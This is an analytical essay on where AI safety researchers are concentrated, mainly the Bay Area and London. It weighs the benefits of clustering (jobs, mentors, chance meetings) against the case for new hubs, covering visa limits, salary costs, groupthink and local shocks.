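London's 20% share of researchers is much higher than its share of AI job adverts, while the Bay Area's 45% is close to its share of adverts. *AI Engineering* (2026), a summary of one job board's data from 27 April 2026, puts 48% of AI job adverts in the Bay Area and 5.6% in London. New York has 10% of the adverts, but only one group on McAleese's technical list, with four FTEs, is clearly based there.

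The job board is a weak source. Its percentages cover only the 4,931 of 6,450 adverts that could be assigned to a region. If none of the other 1,519 were in the Bay Area, the Bay Area's share would fall to 37%. The board collects adverts from companies' online recruitment systems, so it probably misses many government and university jobs. It also shows current openings rather than jobs that people already hold.

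Even so, the gap for London is too large to dismiss, and two employers account for most of it. Without Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, London would have 40 of the remaining 524 FTEs, or 7.6%, close to its share of AI jobs in general. London became a centre for AI safety largely because a leading AI company started there and the British government built a large testing body.

The Bay Area's share is about what one would expect for any kind of AI work. Safety researchers often need access to the most advanced models and the people who build them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco.

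The gap between the two clusters is a little larger per head than in total numbers. With populations of roughly 7.7 million and 9 million, the Bay Area has about 35 safety researchers per million people and London has about 13. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) compares countries' AI workforces both by size and per head.

### Why researchers cluster

People who favour clustering say that it makes jobs and collaborators easier to find. *Location Discussion Takeaways* is a LessWrong post about whether the rationalist community, a group with close ties to early alignment research, should leave the Bay Area. Its author and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in or near the community. The post argues that this was possible only because so many like-minded people lived in the area. Habryka also says he would probably never have relaunched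 LessWrong if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially.

Only one such story is reported with confidence, but the difference between the two clusters supports the point about changing jobs. A researcher who leaves a Bay Area employer on McAleese's list has 20 others nearby, while a researcher who leaves one in London has five others.

Shared offices produce some of the same benefits on a smaller scale. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs writes that the company's first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had met in the office. She also values the lunchtime conversations and says members can introduce each other to people in government and at other labs. LISA chose which testimonials to publish, so we can't infer from them how often members get these benefits.

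For junior researchers, the main attraction is access to senior ones. Scholars on the London extension of MATS visited Google DeepMind, where they could discuss their projects with leading safety researchers, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda says two of his trainees wrote a valuable interpretability paper while using the LISA office. Having a mentor and a good place to work in the same city presumably helped, though they might have written it elsewhere.

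Hiring through chance meetings disadvantages everyone who isn't there. Teichman's interviews showed that organisations already rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, and a person in Nairobi or Denver has fewer chances to earn one.

### The case for spreading out

The clearest argument against clustering is that it excludes people who can't move. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that mid-career professionals are often settled in one city and can't move as easily as recent graduates can. Because the field's greatest shortage is of senior researchers, this may matter more than one would expect from the number of people affected.

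In *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, Price says that many people can't enter the field because they can't afford to move or don't have a strong enough passport to live in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Only about a quarter of the AI safety and policy entries on 80,000 Hours are tagged for visa sponsorship, though these include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Visa restrictions could affect much of the potential workforce, since half of the AI workforce in the United States and two thirds of graduate students in related subjects were born abroad, according to *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey report.

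Employing people in the main hubs also costs more. In a 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours offers $136,000 to $176,000 for a recruiting job in San Francisco, about 30% more than the $104,000 to $135,000 it offers for the same job done remotely elsewhere in the United States. In London it offers £84,000 to £109,000, roughly 16% more than it offers remote workers outside the United States. The gap may be different for technical researchers, because AI companies compete for them.

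Another objection is that people who live and work together come to think alike. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that differences between the British and Bay Area communities have improved the debate, and that more hubs would bring more ideas. It gives no examples of groupthink that a more dispersed field would have avoided. New offices may also not make the field much more independent if they depend on the same funders. LISA, for example, received about $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy (2025), a grantmaker based in San Francisco.

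Clustering also makes the field vulnerable to a single local shock. A commenter on *Location Discussion Takeaways* argued that anyone who thought the United States was likely to collapse within a decade should leave immediately rather than try to time their departure. The commenter didn't believe that forecast, and thought that moving the community's centre away from the Bay Area might destroy the community. Even a smaller shock, such as a sudden restriction on American work visas, could disrupt many employers at once, since 55% of the FTEs on McAleese's list are at organisations clearly based in the United States.

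Starting a new hub is difficult. *There should be more AI safety hubs* acknowledges that people who could run one have other valuable things to do, and that an office needs local researchers to justify it, but they may not come until there is an office. It also acknowledges that new hubs could do harm by drawing people away from places where they would be more productive. It considers money less of an obstacle, though the sums aren't trivial. LISA's 2025 grant of £1.27 million would pay about 13 people for a year at the middle of 80,000 Hours' London salary range.

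Price proposes to solve the chicken-and-egg problem by sending experienced founders to a city for three to six months. Each would set up a hub with a local partner, who would own it from the start. Price did something similar in Lisbon, and says interested people were already there but had nowhere to go. Another outsider founded the Singapore hub with a local contact. A commenter doubted the plan would work elsewhere, arguing that building a hub depends on local knowledge and networks. The commenter also thought existing programmes could give new groups the same advice without sending anyone.
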